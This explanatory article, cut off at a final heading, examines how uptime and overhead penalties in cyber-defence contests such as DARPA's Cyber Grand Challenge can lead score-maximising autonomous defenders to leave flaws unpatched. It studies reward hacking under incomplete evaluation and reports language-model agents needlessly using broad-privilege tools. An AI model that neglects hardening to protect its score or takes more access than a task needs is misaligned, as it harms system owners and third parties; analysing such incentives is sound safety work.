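# Availability penalties and the incentives of autonomous systems to skip self-hardening

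## What are availability penalties and self-hardening?

An availability penalty is any part of a score that falls when a service is down, broken or slower than a baseline. Security contests and researchers who train software to defend networks use such penalties. Companies that run online services do something similar when they set an error budget, the amount of unreliability a service is allowed in a given period. A system self-hardens when it makes itself, or the services it manages, harder to misuse, for example by installing a fix, restoring a clean copy, adding a check or giving up a permission. Most of these steps reduce uptime or speed, so a system built to maximise its score may score highest by leaving itself exposed.

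One example is the DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge, whose final was held in 2016 by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Seven machines attacked one another's software and defended their own, with no human help. *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley, 2018) describes how Brumley's team won with a machine called Mayhem. Mayhem could find a flaw in a program on its own server, write a patch and measure how much the patch slowed the program down. If the slowdown was more than 5%, running the original buggy program could be the better move, unless someone seemed to be attacking it. *House Rules* (Price, Zhivich and colleagues, 2018), written by the designers of the scoring, explains that a service also scored zero for availability in the round in which its patched version was installed. Some teams later told the designers that they had delayed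 patches because of this penalty.

### The basic terms

Availability is the share of time, requests or tests for which a service works correctly and fast enough. Locked Shields, a yearly exercise of NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn, measures it by time. *Design and Implementation of an Availability Scoring System for Cyber Defence Exercises* (Pihelgas, 2019) describes a server that checks every required service at least once a minute and turns the results into an uptime between 0 and 1. The organisers of the Cyber Grand Challenge instead ran a large suite of tests against each patched program and compared the number it passed with the number the original passed. Downtime is the time during which a service fails the standard, including time when it responds with wrong answers.

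Overhead is the extra time, memory, steps or money that a protective measure requires. A service can be up all day and still have high overhead. The Cyber Grand Challenge penalized overhead as well because, as Price and colleagues point out, many security products have failed to find wide use because they slow systems down too much.

A patch is a change to installed software that corrects a fault. *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), published by the US standards agency NIST, lists the ways in which patching interrupts work. Staff may have to restart the patched program or reboot the whole machine. The patch may also change settings unintentionally or break something. If it breaks something, staff have to remove it or restore the system from a backup. Testing the patch first lowers that risk, but it takes time, during which attackers can exploit the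 fault.

People use "hardening" in both narrow and broad senses. OpenSSF (2025), which works on open-source software security, quotes a narrow NIST definition (patching vulnerabilities and turning off nonessential services) but itself counts any process that reduces vulnerabilities or mitigates risk. Brumley uses the word for general protections that Mayhem added to a program whether or not it had found a bug there, and he compares them to seatbelts. Mayhem wrote separate patches for particular crashes, then measured the candidates and picked which to deploy. The broad sense suits this problem best, since general protections and targeted fixes can both lower a system's score.

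An autonomous defender is software that decides when to patch, restore, block or restrict without human involvement. Mayhem was one, and so is the language-model agent whose instructions appear in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025). That agent gets the password to a server, an order to patch vulnerabilities while keeping the service available, and an address where it can check whether the contest currently counts its service as working. The product in SC Media's *Harness launches AI agents to find and fix software vulnerabilities* (2026) falls just outside the definition. Its agents find flaws, then draft and validate fixes, but a developer approves each fix. The developer can consider factors that no score measures, whereas an autonomous defender has only the objective its builders gave it.

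### Repairing services and restricting oneself

A system can harden itself by limiting its own actions as well as by repairing the services it runs. This matters most for AI agents, which are language models that act through tools such as email, files or a command line. An agent can ask for confirmation before it deletes something, choose a read-only tool over one that can also write data, or verify a change before moving on. Like a server restart, these precautions delay the user's task.

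Security engineers have long called part of this least privilege. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) applies the principle to agents, recommending that their capabilities be limited to what the current task needs and that the limit change with the task. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) adds that high-impact actions should require a confirmation that states the actual effect, such as which email goes to whom with which attachment, because "continue?" alone tells the user very little. But according to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), an agent typically has the same access to every tool whether or not the task requires it. Part of the reason is that nobody is in a good position to write the access policy. The developer of an ordinary program knows what it should do,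 but an agent takes its task from a user who may know nothing about security.

Many agents do not restrict themselves when given the choice. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, gave eleven language models 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with six tools, three narrow and three broad, and any one of them could complete it. A calendar question, for instance, might need only a calendar reader, but the agent could also use a tool that opened the user's whole workspace. Six of the models used a broad tool needlessly in more than 30% of cases. The worst, Qwen3-8B, did so in 64.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed under 10%. The researchers also made the narrow tools fail occasionally with errors unrelated to permissions, such as a dropped connection. GPT-5.2 used a broad tool immediately in 5 cases, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after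 trying two in 35.

This is suggestive, but it isn't yet evidence about penalties, because apart from a limit of five turns, nothing in the set-up penalized the agents for delay. The experiment shows that the agents leaned toward the easier route, but not that a score caused them to. The evidence on repair is older and stronger. For more than twenty years, people have run contests that score repair. The machines of 2016 played a full final under published rules, and the contest's designers could interview the teams about why they had held back patches. Work on self-restriction dates mostly from 2025 and 2026 and relies heavily on simulated tools.

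### How attack-defence contests work

Much of the evidence on repair comes from attack-defence capture the flag contests. The format took shape in 2002 at DEF CON, a long-running hacker conference. Before then, *Hit 'em Where it Hurts* recounts, all the teams attacked one shared machine. From 2002, each team received an identical copy of a system full of vulnerable services and had to keep its own copy running while breaking into everyone else's. Because the copies are identical, a team that finds a hole in its own service has found the same hole in its rivals'.

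A flag is a short, unique, random-looking piece of data. ENOWARS's *Playing a CTF*, a guide for contestants, explains what happens to it:

- The organisers' game server stores a fresh flag in each team's copy of each service every few minutes, using only the functions that the service offers to any user.
- It keeps a token that belongs to the flag, and later uses the token to fetch the flag back. If the fetch fails, the service counts as broken.
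- Other teams have no token. They need an exploit to read the flag, and they score by handing it in before it goes stale.

Teams normally get an hour alone with their machine before the network opens. The contest then runs in rounds, and new flags keep arriving, so an unpatched hole loses points in every round. Attackers try to steal the flags, but the game server also checks for them, so a team can't protect its flags by deleting them. The network disguises where each request comes from so that a defender can't easily tell the game server from an attacker. Otherwise a team could let the game server in and block everyone else. Pihelgas gives this reason for changing the Locked Shields server's addresses every five to ten minutes.

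In iCTF, for example, a contest hosted at the University of California, Santa Barbara, each team's copy of each service is worth 50 points a round. If the service is up and nobody has exploited it, the team keeps the points. If rivals have exploited it, they split the points among themselves. If it is down, the teams that kept the same service running split them. A team therefore loses the same 50 points whether its service is offline or exploited. Language models now play such matches too, and in the 23 matches of *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), the most common result was a draw in which both sides kept their services fully up and neither captured a flag.

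### Why scorers charge for downtime

Scoring security alone and letting defenders patch as much as they liked would be simpler, but, as Price and colleagues observe, anyone can write a perfectly secure program that does nothing. The computer scientist Gene Spafford made the same point in 1989, in a line that Farrow (2014) quotes in *Musings*: "The only truly secure system is one that is powered off". Even without malice or malfunction, a defender that maximised a pure security score would switch off everything in its care.

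A penalty for downtime is only as effective as the check that detects it. Locked Shields penalises downtime, and Pihelgas reports that some teams there put up dummy services that answered any request on the right port but did nothing else. Others converted a whole website into static pages, which looked normal and gave attackers far less to break, but no longer connected to a database. The organisers responded with scripts that log in to an online shop, browse and put goods in the cart, as a customer would.

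Locked Shields also shows how steep the penalty can be. A service with weight $W$ and uptime $U$ earns $W \times W^{U-1}$ points. With a weight of 1,000, a service with 90% uptime earns only about 500. The exercise lasts 16 hours, so 90% uptime means roughly an hour and a half offline, and even ten minutes of downtime loses about 70 points. A service with a weight of 10 keeps nearly 80% of its points at 90% uptime, so the rule penalizes the most important services most heavily. Pihelgas defends this on the grounds that real-world operators commonly expect 99.9% uptime, or about ten minutes of downtime a week. Availability makes up about a third of the positive points teams can earn, roughly as much as they can lose to successful attacks. NECCDL, an American collegiate contest, bases half of the defenders' score on availability and integrity, and successful attacks can subtract up to half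 of a team's possible points.

A contest can also protect function without an uptime score, as the 2018 DEF CON contest did. Under its rules, Order of the Overflow's *A New Order for a New Era*, the organisers ran every team's services themselves, refused any patch that failed their tests, and reversed patches that caused failures later. This removes the temptation to switch things off, but it requires an organiser who controls all the machines and has good tests for each service.

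### Two real harms

Uptime is a legitimate concern even when the goal is security, because protective work sometimes breaks things. On 5 December 2025, engineers at Cloudflare, which carries web traffic for many sites, were adjusting its firewall to shield customers from a critical flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the adjustment, so they turned it off using a system that sends changes to the entire network within seconds. No attacker was involved, but the change triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years. Cloudflare (2025) reports that the outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28% of its web traffic.

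Automated patching carries the same danger. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two leading models of mid-2026 patch six serious vulnerabilities in real software. Few of the patches closed every known route of attack without wrongly changing what the program did. A defender that used such tools to patch at every opportunity would do damage, and a score that ignored broken function would not reflect that damage.

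Leaving a known flaw open is dangerous too, probably more so than when the contest designers wrote their rules. Once a vendor publishes a fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw it repairs. Google reports that an AI framework turned security patches into exploits with no human involved (Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*). That shortens the time a patch can safely be delayed.

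Souppaya and Scarfone think that organisations tend to misjudge the balance because managers see an outage from patching as self-inflicted and an outage from an attack as caused by a third party, so they postpone routine patches. Yet the organisation can largely control when and how patching disrupts its work, while it has little control over a break-in, after which it will probably have to install the missing patch anyway.

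An autonomous defender has no such bias unless its builders put one in, but its scoring rules set a penalty for each harm. The penalty for a breach (the scored loss) may differ greatly from the harm the breach would do to the system's owner (the true loss). Whether the defender installs a patch then depends on how likely an attack is and how the penalty for downtime compares with the scored loss.

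## When does leaving a weakness open score better than fixing it?

A defender that maximises its score will leave a weakness open whenever it expects attackers to take fewer points than the patch would. Suppose a service has $N$ scoring periods left and earns $v$ points in each period of normal running. In any one period there is a chance $q$ that an attacker breaches it, and each breached period subtracts the scored loss, $L$. A defender that never patches can expect a total of

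$$N(v - qL).$$

Installing the patch takes the service down for $d$ periods. From then on the patched service runs more slowly and forfeits a fraction $s$ of its points. If the patch stops every attack, a defender that installs it immediately earns

$$(N-d)\,v\,(1-s).$$

Patching therefore pays when

$$NqL > dv + (N-d)sv.$$

The left side is the number of points that attackers would take if the hole stayed open. The right side is the points lost to the restart, $dv$, plus the points lost to the slowdown in all later periods, $(N-d)sv$. Dividing both sides by $NL$ gives the patching threshold, the value of $q$ above which patching scores better.

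### A worked example

Suppose a service earns 10 points per period for 100 periods and loses 50 points for each breach. A patch that prevents breaches takes the service offline for two periods and then slows it by 5%. Patching therefore loses 20 points during installation and 49 from the slowdown, or 69 in total. If an unpatched service has a probability $q$ of being breached in each period, its expected loss is $100 \times q \times 50$ points. Leaving the weakness open therefore scores better on average when $q$ is below about 1.4%.

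Without the slowdown, the threshold would be 0.4%. The restart lowers the defender's score once, but the slowdown lowers it in every period, so in this example the slowdown has the larger total effect once the service has more than 42 periods to run. As the horizon grows, the threshold falls towards $sv/L$, which is 1% here. A 5% slowdown is therefore enough to make leaving the weakness open score better whenever the chance of a breach is under 1% per period, however long the service will run.

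Suppose that the true loss from a breach is 500 points, and that the owner values uptime and speed exactly as the score does. Patching is then better for the owner once the chance of a breach exceeds about 0.14%, but leaving the hole open scores higher until the chance reaches 1.4%. At a 1% chance, never patching scores 950 and patching scores 931, so the defender leaves the hole open to gain 19 points. To the owner, never patching is worth only 500 points, while patching is worth 931.

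Below 0.14%, the owner also does better without the patch. An unpatched weakness isn't by itself evidence of a bad scoring rule.

All of this assumes that the patch stops every attack. If it stopped only half of them, the defender would lose the same 69 points for about half the protection, and the threshold would rise to about 2.7%. Partial protection is common. *Software Updates Strategies* (Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci, 2022) estimated that a company that installed every update on the day of release would still have been compromised in 14% to 33% of the attacks it faced, because attackers sometimes use a flaw before a fix exists. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which covers the 2025 investigations of Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, reports that exploitation of a flaw began, on average, seven days before the patch came out. Installing the patch at that point doesn't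 remove an attacker who is already inside.

### What widens the gap

The tenfold gap in the example comes entirely from setting $L$ at a tenth of the true loss. Several other features of scoring can widen the gap.

A scorer can only subtract points for breaches it detects. If it detects half of them, the defender's expected loss halves and its threshold doubles to about 2.8%, while the owner's threshold doesn't change. Contest organisers detect most thefts, since a thief has to hand in the flag to score. Detection is harder for companies. In Mandiant's cases, the median time between a break-in and its discovery was 14 days, but 122 days for espionage, and the victim found the first evidence itself in only 52% of investigations. Kutscher adds that the BRICKSTORM backdoor has stayed in place for nearly 400 days, while companies commonly keep logs for 90. These figures exclude breaches that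 nobody found. If an owner graded its defender every quarter, the typical espionage breach would be discovered after the grade for the quarter in which it began.

The formula also counts each breach as ending with the period. If an intruder who gets in stays in, an unpatched service with a 1% chance of breach per period would spend about 37 of its 100 periods breached, where the original formula counts one. The threshold then drops from 1.4% to about 0.03%. A score that subtracts 50 points once per breach misses nearly all of this harm. Restoring the service doesn't always end the breach. BRICKSTORM routinely survives reboots, and ransomware groups now delete the backups that a victim would restore from. Theft can also do lasting harm, because the owner of a customer database can't replace its contents the way contest organisers replace a stolen flag within minutes.

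Short horizons matter because a contest or a training episode ends, while the owner's server usually keeps running. With the other numbers unchanged, the thresholds are:

| Periods left | Threshold under the score ($L = 50$) | Owner's threshold (true loss 500) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.8% | 0.48% |
| 100 | 1.4% | 0.14% |
| 1,000 | 1.04% | 0.10% |

If the defender's score covers ten periods but the owner will run the service for a thousand, the figures to compare are 4.8% and 0.10%, which differ by a factor of nearly fifty. By the same arithmetic, at a 1.5% chance of breach, a score-maximising defender stops installing patches once fewer than 76 periods remain. An owner whose horizon ended at the same time would keep patching until fewer than three remained.

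A patch is certain to lower the score, but its benefit is uncertain. A defender that maximises its expected score treats a sure loss of 69 points and an expected loss of 69 points alike, but it needs to know $q$ to calculate the expected loss. It can measure the slowdown on its own machine in minutes, whereas it has to estimate $q$, the chance of an attack, from rare events. At 1% per period, about 90% of ten-period episodes contain no breach, so a system that learns from a small number of episodes will mostly see no penalty for leaving the flaw open. Real attacks on any particular flaw are rare too. The security company Rapid7 counted 146 newly disclosed severe flaws with confirmed exploitation in 2025, and its *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) puts the exploited share at 0.8%, up from less than 0.1% in 2022. That share includes any flaw exploited anywhere, so the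 chance that a given server is hit is usually lower still.

Even the owner's threshold may be too high for everyone else, because attackers use compromised machines against other people. *Network Software Security and User Incentives* models users who bear the cost of patching and whose unpatched machines endanger others on the network. It finds that for commercial software, when the security risk and the cost of patching are both high, paying users a rebate for patching works better than either leaving the choice to them or making patches mandatory.

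### Paying for what can be measured

The economics paper *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies a general version of this problem for human workers. A worker divides effort among several tasks, some of which the employer can measure well and others badly or not at all, and the wage rises with measured performance. In one example, a factory worker has to produce goods and also look after the machine. If the employer pays by the item, the worker makes more items and neglects the machine. For an autonomous defender, uptime corresponds to the items and self-hardening to looking after the machine.

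When an hour on either task is equally tiring, the worker spends the next hour on whichever task pays more, so both get attention only if another hour on each pays the same. If the employer can't measure upkeep, extra upkeep earns nothing, so the worker will do both only if extra output earns nothing too. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a version of this for a contractor who remodels a home. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the contractor's attention to detail, and without that attention the job is worthless. The best contract is a fixed fee with no bonus for punctuality, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

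I'd be wary of carrying that particular remedy over to software.

It works because the model's workers enjoy some amount of work for its own sake and, up to that amount, will split their time as the employer asks. A program that only maximises a score has no such motivation. If every action earns the same score, it has no reason to prefer one to another, so removing the reward for uptime wouldn't by itself produce any hardening.

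Other parts of the model transfer better. An employer can encourage a task by rewarding it or by weakening the rewards for competing activities. The employer can also restrict what the worker may do, or split the work by giving the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. Many companies have split the work roughly this way for patching. The security specialist Adam Shostack wrote in a slide deck that IT departments are "rated on measured uptime" and security departments on break-ins, and that this leads to huge fights. Splitting the work means somebody argues for the patch, though the trade-off remains.

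Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the model to AI agents. They prove that if an evaluation covers only some of the qualities the owner cares about, and the agent's effort is limited, the agent will generally put less effort into the uncovered qualities than the owner would want. Their model also handles qualities that the evaluation covers but underweights, which is closer to the patching example. The agent gives such a quality the weight $\lambda r + (1-\lambda)w$, where $r$ is the evaluator's weight, $w$ is the owner's, and $\lambda$ is the degree to which the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour. An agent that has partly absorbed its owner's aims therefore neglects the quality less than one driven only by the score. With a scored loss of 50 and a true loss of 500, an agent halfway between the two would act as if the loss from a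 breach were 275, and its patching threshold would be about 0.25%.

One of their corollaries is too strong, though. It states that any covered quality gets too little effort if the evaluator weights it below its true value. But because effort is limited, only relative weights matter. An evaluator who halved the weight of every covered quality would still draw effort towards all of them and away from the uncovered ones. The incentive to patch therefore depends on how the penalty for a breach compares with the penalty for downtime.

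### When to patch

So far the choice has been to patch now or never, and those are the only options worth considering if the chance of attack stays constant. Each period of delay avoids the slowdown, $sv$, but adds the expected breach loss, $qL$. If patching raises the score at all, it therefore does so most when done immediately.

*Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (Beattie, Arnold and colleagues, 2002) explains that waiting to install a patch can make sense because administrators find out in the meantime whether it is bad. When a vendor releases a patch, nobody knows whether it will break things, but the chance of an undiscovered fault falls as other people install it and report problems. Meanwhile, attackers learn about the flaw it fixes and share tools for exploiting it, so the chance of a breach rises.

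At time $t$ after release, the expected cost of patching is

$$c_{\text{patch}}(t) = p_{\text{fail}}(t)\,e_{\text{recover}} + e_{\text{patch}},$$

where $p_{\text{fail}}$ is the chance that the patch is bad, $e_{\text{recover}}$ is the expense of recovering from a bad patch, and $e_{\text{patch}}$ is the expense of installing any patch. The expected cost of not patching is

$$c_{\text{nopatch}}(t) = p_{\text{breach}}(t)\,e_{\text{breach}}.$$

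Beattie and colleagues advise patching as soon as patching costs no more than not patching. If installation costs almost nothing and a breach costs $C$ times as much as a bad patch, the rule reduces to patching as soon as $p_{\text{fail}}(t) \le C\,p_{\text{breach}}(t)$.

To estimate $p_{\text{fail}}$, they examined 136 publicly listed flaws from 1999 to 2001. Vendors had issued patches for 112 of them and later revised or withdrew 20 of those patches, or 18%. Half of the faults in these patches came to light within 17.5 days, though one took 500. The curve of faults discovered over time flattened at about 10 days and again at about 30, so they suggested patching at those times. The suggested times reflect only the reliability of patches, because they had no comparable data for $p_{\text{breach}}$, which depends heavily on the site, and left each administrator to estimate it.

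The rule itself is also flawed. Total risk is lowest when one more day of waiting would add as much breach risk as it removes in bad-patch risk. The paper instead places the minimum where the two curves cross, which isn't generally correct. Suppose 18% of patches are bad, half of the remaining faults come to light every 17.5 days, the chance of a breach grows by 0.8 percentage points a day, and a breach and a bad patch are equally harmful. The curves cross at about day 13, when the two risks add up to 21%. Patching on day zero carries a risk of only 18%, so following the rule delays the patch too long when attackers move quickly.

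Bad patches raise the patching threshold only slightly in the worked example. If 18% of patches fail and each failure loses another 50 points, that adds 9 points to the 69, and the threshold rises from 1.4% to about 1.6%. But people may give bad patches more weight than this. Shostack, who co-wrote the 2002 paper, observed in a post to the security mailing list Bugtraq that administrators remember bad patches and forget good ones.

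Attackers have become much faster since 2002, which favours a shorter wait. But updates may now contain malicious code that someone has planted, a risk the 2002 model left out. Some programmers respond with a "dependency cooldown", a rule that their project ignores any new version of outside software until it is several days old. According to *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026), the developer William Woodruff examined ten prominent attacks of this kind and found that attackers usually had less than a week to do damage. Woodruff concluded that a seven-day cooldown would avoid most of these attacks.

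Critics reply that people who wait are free-riding on those who don't. Beattie and colleagues had conceded in a footnote that their advice would work much less well if everyone followed it. Woodruff answers that security companies have a financial incentive to inspect new packages, so somebody will look even if most users wait. This is convincing for malicious code, which a specialist can find by inspection, but less so for a legitimate patch that breaks some unusual configuration, because that fault may appear only when somebody with the configuration installs it. If thousands of autonomous defenders shared one waiting rule, they could all wait out the period and learn very little. And when an update fixes a security flaw, as Willison (2025) notes, delaying it gives attackers more time in which they could exploit the flaw.

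### Rational delay and neglect

Beattie and colleagues call an administrator's failure to patch promptly "a rational choice", and often it is. Di Tizio and colleagues tested this against 350 campaigns by 86 skilled hacking groups between 2008 and 2020, using the release histories of five common Windows products. A company that installed only the versions that fixed publicly known flaws could skip 88% of updates and face about the same odds of compromise as one that installed everything. Delaying updates was much more dangerous. Compared with updating immediately, waiting one month multiplied the odds of compromise by 4.9, and waiting three months multiplied them by 9.1.

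Yet companies take about three months to patch. Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*, reports a median of 87 days for flaws that attackers are known to have exploited and 107 days for the rest. The fear of bad patches can't easily explain 87 days, at least if faults still surface as quickly as they did in 2002. It also can't explain why known exploitation, which should raise $q$ a great deal, shortens the median by only 20 days. Some of the delay surely comes from testing and staff shortages, which are real constraints. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) recommends that organisations work out which of their deployment safeguards are critical and which are just bureaucratic inertia.

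An autonomous defender's choice to leave a weakness open is rational if the owner, knowing what the defender knows and counting the true loss, would do the same. It is neglect if the owner would patch and the defender holds back only because its score undercounts the harm. The two can look identical for the first few days after a patch's release. But a defender waiting for reports of faults will install the patch once enough time has passed without any, whereas one whose estimate of $q$ stays below its patching threshold will leave the weakness open however good the patch proves to be.

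## How did the Cyber Grand Challenge charge for a patch?

In the final of the Cyber Grand Challenge, installing a patch took a service offline for a round, and the machine lost all of the service's points for that round. It lost only half of them for a round in which a rival exploited the flaw. A patch therefore raised a machine's score only if it prevented more than two rounds of successful attacks.

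DARPA ran two scored events. In the 2015 qualifier, each team's machine received 131 services with planted flaws and had 24 hours to return repaired versions. The best seven machines advanced to the final, where DARPA introduced and removed 82 new services over 96 rounds. DARPA called the machines cyber reasoning systems. It called each service a challenge set, because one service could consist of several programs.

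### The formula

Both events used the same formula for each service:

$$\text{score} = \text{availability} \times \text{security} \times \text{evaluation}.$$

In the final, the organisers scored every service in every round and added up the scores. Availability measured how well the service worked after the machine had submitted a patched binary to replace the original. Security measured how well the service withstood attacks, and evaluation rewarded the machine's own attacks on others.

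An attack was a proof of vulnerability, an input or program that demonstrates a flaw by making the target misbehave. In the qualifier it only had to crash the target, but in the final it had to either crash the target with particular values in the processor, which stood in for taking control of a computer, or read four bytes from a secret page of memory, which stood in for stealing data.

| Term | Qualifier (2015) | Final (2016) |
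|---|---|---|
| Availability | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1, and always 0 in the round when a replacement goes in |
| Security | 0 if the program blocks none of the organisers' attacks; otherwise above 1, up to 2 | 1 if any rival's attack succeeds; otherwise 2 |
| Evaluation | 2 if the machine proves a flaw in the original program; otherwise 1 | 1 plus the share of rivals that the machine exploits |
| Maximum | 4 per service | 4 per service-round, displayed as 400 points |

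When a program in the qualifier blocked at least one of the organisers' attacks, its security score was

$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{reference} + \text{consensus}).$$

Reference is the fraction of the organisers' attacks that the program blocked. Consensus is 1 if the program blocked every attack that other teams had submitted, and 0 otherwise. A program that blocked one of the organisers' two attacks but failed to block a rival's attack would have scored 1.25 for security.

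Price and colleagues multiplied the three terms to signal that all parts of the contest mattered equally and that a team couldn't win by excelling at only one. The qualifier nearly achieved this, because a machine that failed completely at either availability or defence scored zero. In the final, a machine that failed completely at availability still scored zero for the round, but one that failed completely at security lost only half its score.

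### How the organisers measured availability

The organisers scored function and performance separately, then used the lower score as the availability score. A patch that broke a few features and also slowed the program down therefore lost points only for the worse problem.

The function score depended on the share of tests that the replacement passed. DARPA promised at least 1,000 tests for each program in the qualifier in its *Cyber Grand Challenge Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2016). Each service's author also wrote a generator for its tests, and each test contained a request and the logic for checking the reply.

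The performance score depended on the largest of several overheads. DARPA's *Scoring a Challenge Binary Set*, a guide to help teams estimate their scores, explains how to calculate them. Time overhead is the processor time the replacement uses across all the tests, divided by the time a reference program uses, minus 1. Memory overhead is the average of two such ratios, one for peak memory and one for the number of times the program requests another page of memory, minus 1. File size overhead is the replacement's file size divided by the reference program's, minus 1, but the organisers divided this result by four before comparing it with the other overheads.

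Suppose a patch adds 8% to running time, 12% to peak memory and 4% to page requests, and makes the file 60% larger. The overheads are 8% for time, 8% for memory (the average of 12% and 4%) and 15% for file size (60% divided by four). The patch's overhead is the largest of these, 15%, so reducing its time or memory use wouldn't improve the score.

DARPA (2014) announced that time and memory overhead would carry no penalty up to 10% in the qualifier and 5% in the final. For file size, the allowances were 40% and 20%, which come to the same 10% and 5% after the division by four. The final added a measure of elapsed time to capture delays from the filters that machines could place on their network traffic.

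Price and colleagues graph the qualifier's penalty curves. The performance score stayed at 1 up to 10% overhead, then fell faster than linearly to 0 at 100%. A program with 55% overhead, halfway between those points, kept less than half its score. The function curve had a similar shape, and a program that passed half its tests kept less than half its score. The designers chose these curves to separate the better teams from one another.

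For the final, DARPA didn't publish the curves at all, but teams could infer them from practice matches against a "sparring partner". *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017), an account by the team that finished third, describes sessions of about half an hour, or five rounds. The team knew how much overhead was allowed without penalty, but not the penalty for exceeding it. The account also reports that DARPA's measurements of identical, unpatched programs differed noticeably between teams. Price and colleagues had withheld the details partly to prevent gaming, and they later concluded that the ambiguity had led some teams to model the penalty incorrectly.

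Price and colleagues describe overhead as a comparison with the original program, but DARPA's FAQ and scoring guide both specify a comparison with a version that a human expert had already patched. DARPA's two documents date from the time of the contest and are probably right. Their rule is also better, because it penalises a machine only for the overhead it adds beyond a defence that is known to work. If a proper fix needs an extra check that takes 3% more time, the expert's version needs it too, so a machine that makes the same fix has no overhead under this rule.

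The measurement still penalized small programs heavily. Computers allocate memory in fixed-size pages, and some of the contest's services used so few that, according to the designers, one extra page could reduce availability to zero. When a team asked for looser limits, DARPA declined, partly because human experts had long managed to keep page use low.

### What a machine earned by doing nothing

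A machine that returned the original program untouched in the qualifier scored $1 \times 0 \times 1 = 0$, because its availability was perfect but every reference attack worked. Almost any patch was therefore better than none. A patch that cut availability to 0.3 but blocked every attack would have scored 0.6.

In the final, the organisers ran no reference attacks. A machine that did nothing kept full availability. According to *the only winning move* (fuzyll, 2016), a blogger's analysis of DARPA's published data, it earned 200 points in a service-round without a successful attack and 100 points in one with a successful attack. The same clumsy patch would have earned 60 points a round, less than the 100 points the unpatched program earned while rivals were exploiting it.

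The organisers had added their own reference attacks to the qualifier to stop cheating. The event ran online and was open to many teams, so DARPA worried that one competitor might register several others as puppets. The puppets could submit attacks that all contained a secret string, and the main team could submit programs that rejected any input containing it. Those programs would appear to block many attacks without containing any real fixes. A program therefore had to block at least one reference attack to score anything, since cheats could not control those attacks.

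Price and colleagues dropped reference attacks from the final because they expected machines to keep changing their programs. An attack often depends on exactly where things are in memory, so one written for the original program would probably stop working once a machine replaced that program. This is a good reason not to judge patched programs by reference attacks, but the attacks would still work on a program that was never patched. The organisers could have used them only on unpatched programs, although a machine could then have escaped them with a trivial change. In hindsight, the designers accept that reference attacks might have given the finalists more reason to deploy defences.

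fuzyll points out that the only way to lose security points in the final was for another team to find the flaw, but still defends the design. On this view the contest was about understanding flaws, and the machines that scored consistently were those with both a patch and a proof. That explains why the organisers rewarded proofs, but not why a flaw they had planted themselves should cost a machine nothing until a rival found it.

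### The price of a patch in the final

A replacement program took two rounds to reach the network. If a machine submitted one in round 10, the service went down in round 11 and scored zero, while rivals could download and study the new program. The replacement began running in round 12. A new network filter also took the service down for a round, but resubmitting files identical to those in use did not.

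Suppose the service has $R$ rounds left, starting with the round of downtime, and expects $X$ of them to contain a successful attack if the machine doesn't patch. Its expected score without the patch is

$$200R - 100X.$$

Now suppose the patch stops every attack but loses a fraction $s$ of the availability score in each later round. The machine then earns nothing in the first round and $200(1-s)$ in each of the other $R-1$, for a total of

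$$200(1-s)(R-1).$$

The second total is larger when

$$X > 2 + 2s(R-1).$$

This is the general patching threshold with a scored loss equal to half of what the service normally earns in a round. The 2 comes from dividing the 200 points lost in a round of downtime by the 100 points lost to each successful attack. The final didn't penalize overhead of up to 5%, so $s$ must be the fraction of the availability score lost rather than the raw slowdown. A patch that made the program 4% slower had an $s$ of zero.

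A patch that doesn't reduce availability raises the total score if it prevents more than two exploited rounds, however many rounds remain. If the patch reduces availability by 5% and 21 rounds remain, it has to prevent more than four. The table gives the break-even number of exploited rounds, with its share of the remaining rounds in brackets.

| Rounds left | No availability lost | 5% lost | 20% lost |
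|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 (25%) | 2.7 (34%) | 4.8 (60%) |
| 15 | 2 (13%) | 3.4 (23%) | 7.6 (51%) |
| 21 | 2 (10%) | 4 (19%) | 10 (48%) |

The first two rows reflect how long services lasted. DARPA committed to planning at least ten rounds for each service, and the earliest a new service could be down was its third round, which leaves eight. The round-by-round counts in fuzyll's analysis add up to 1,422 service-rounds, or about 17 for each of the 82 services, so a machine that patched a typical service as early as possible had about 15 rounds left. Machines couldn't calculate this exactly during the contest because DARPA didn't tell them in advance when it would remove a service.

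A patch that loses half or more of the availability score can never improve a machine's total score. Once running, the patched program scores at most 100 points a round, which the unpatched program scores even under constant attack, and the machine also gives up a round to install the patch. If the final kept the qualifier's rule of zero availability at 100% overhead, a patch would have lost half of the availability score at an overhead of about 52% or less.

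The machine's own attacks don't change the threshold as long as they succeed equally often with and without the patch. The evaluation term multiplies the rest of the machine's score for the service, so it increases the points lost to downtime and to being exploited in the same proportion. A machine that was exploiting all six rivals through a service would lose 400 points by taking that service down for a round and 200 by being exploited.

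But prizes depended on rank, which made patching somewhat more attractive than the formula implies. A machine that exploited one of its six rivals raised its own evaluation term by one sixth, which added about 33 points to its score if its own copy of the service was fully available and secure. Each exploited round therefore put the victim about 133 points further behind that attacker, instead of 100. This lowers the break-even point for a patch with no slowdown from 2 exploited rounds to 1.5.

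### Why the designers charged so much

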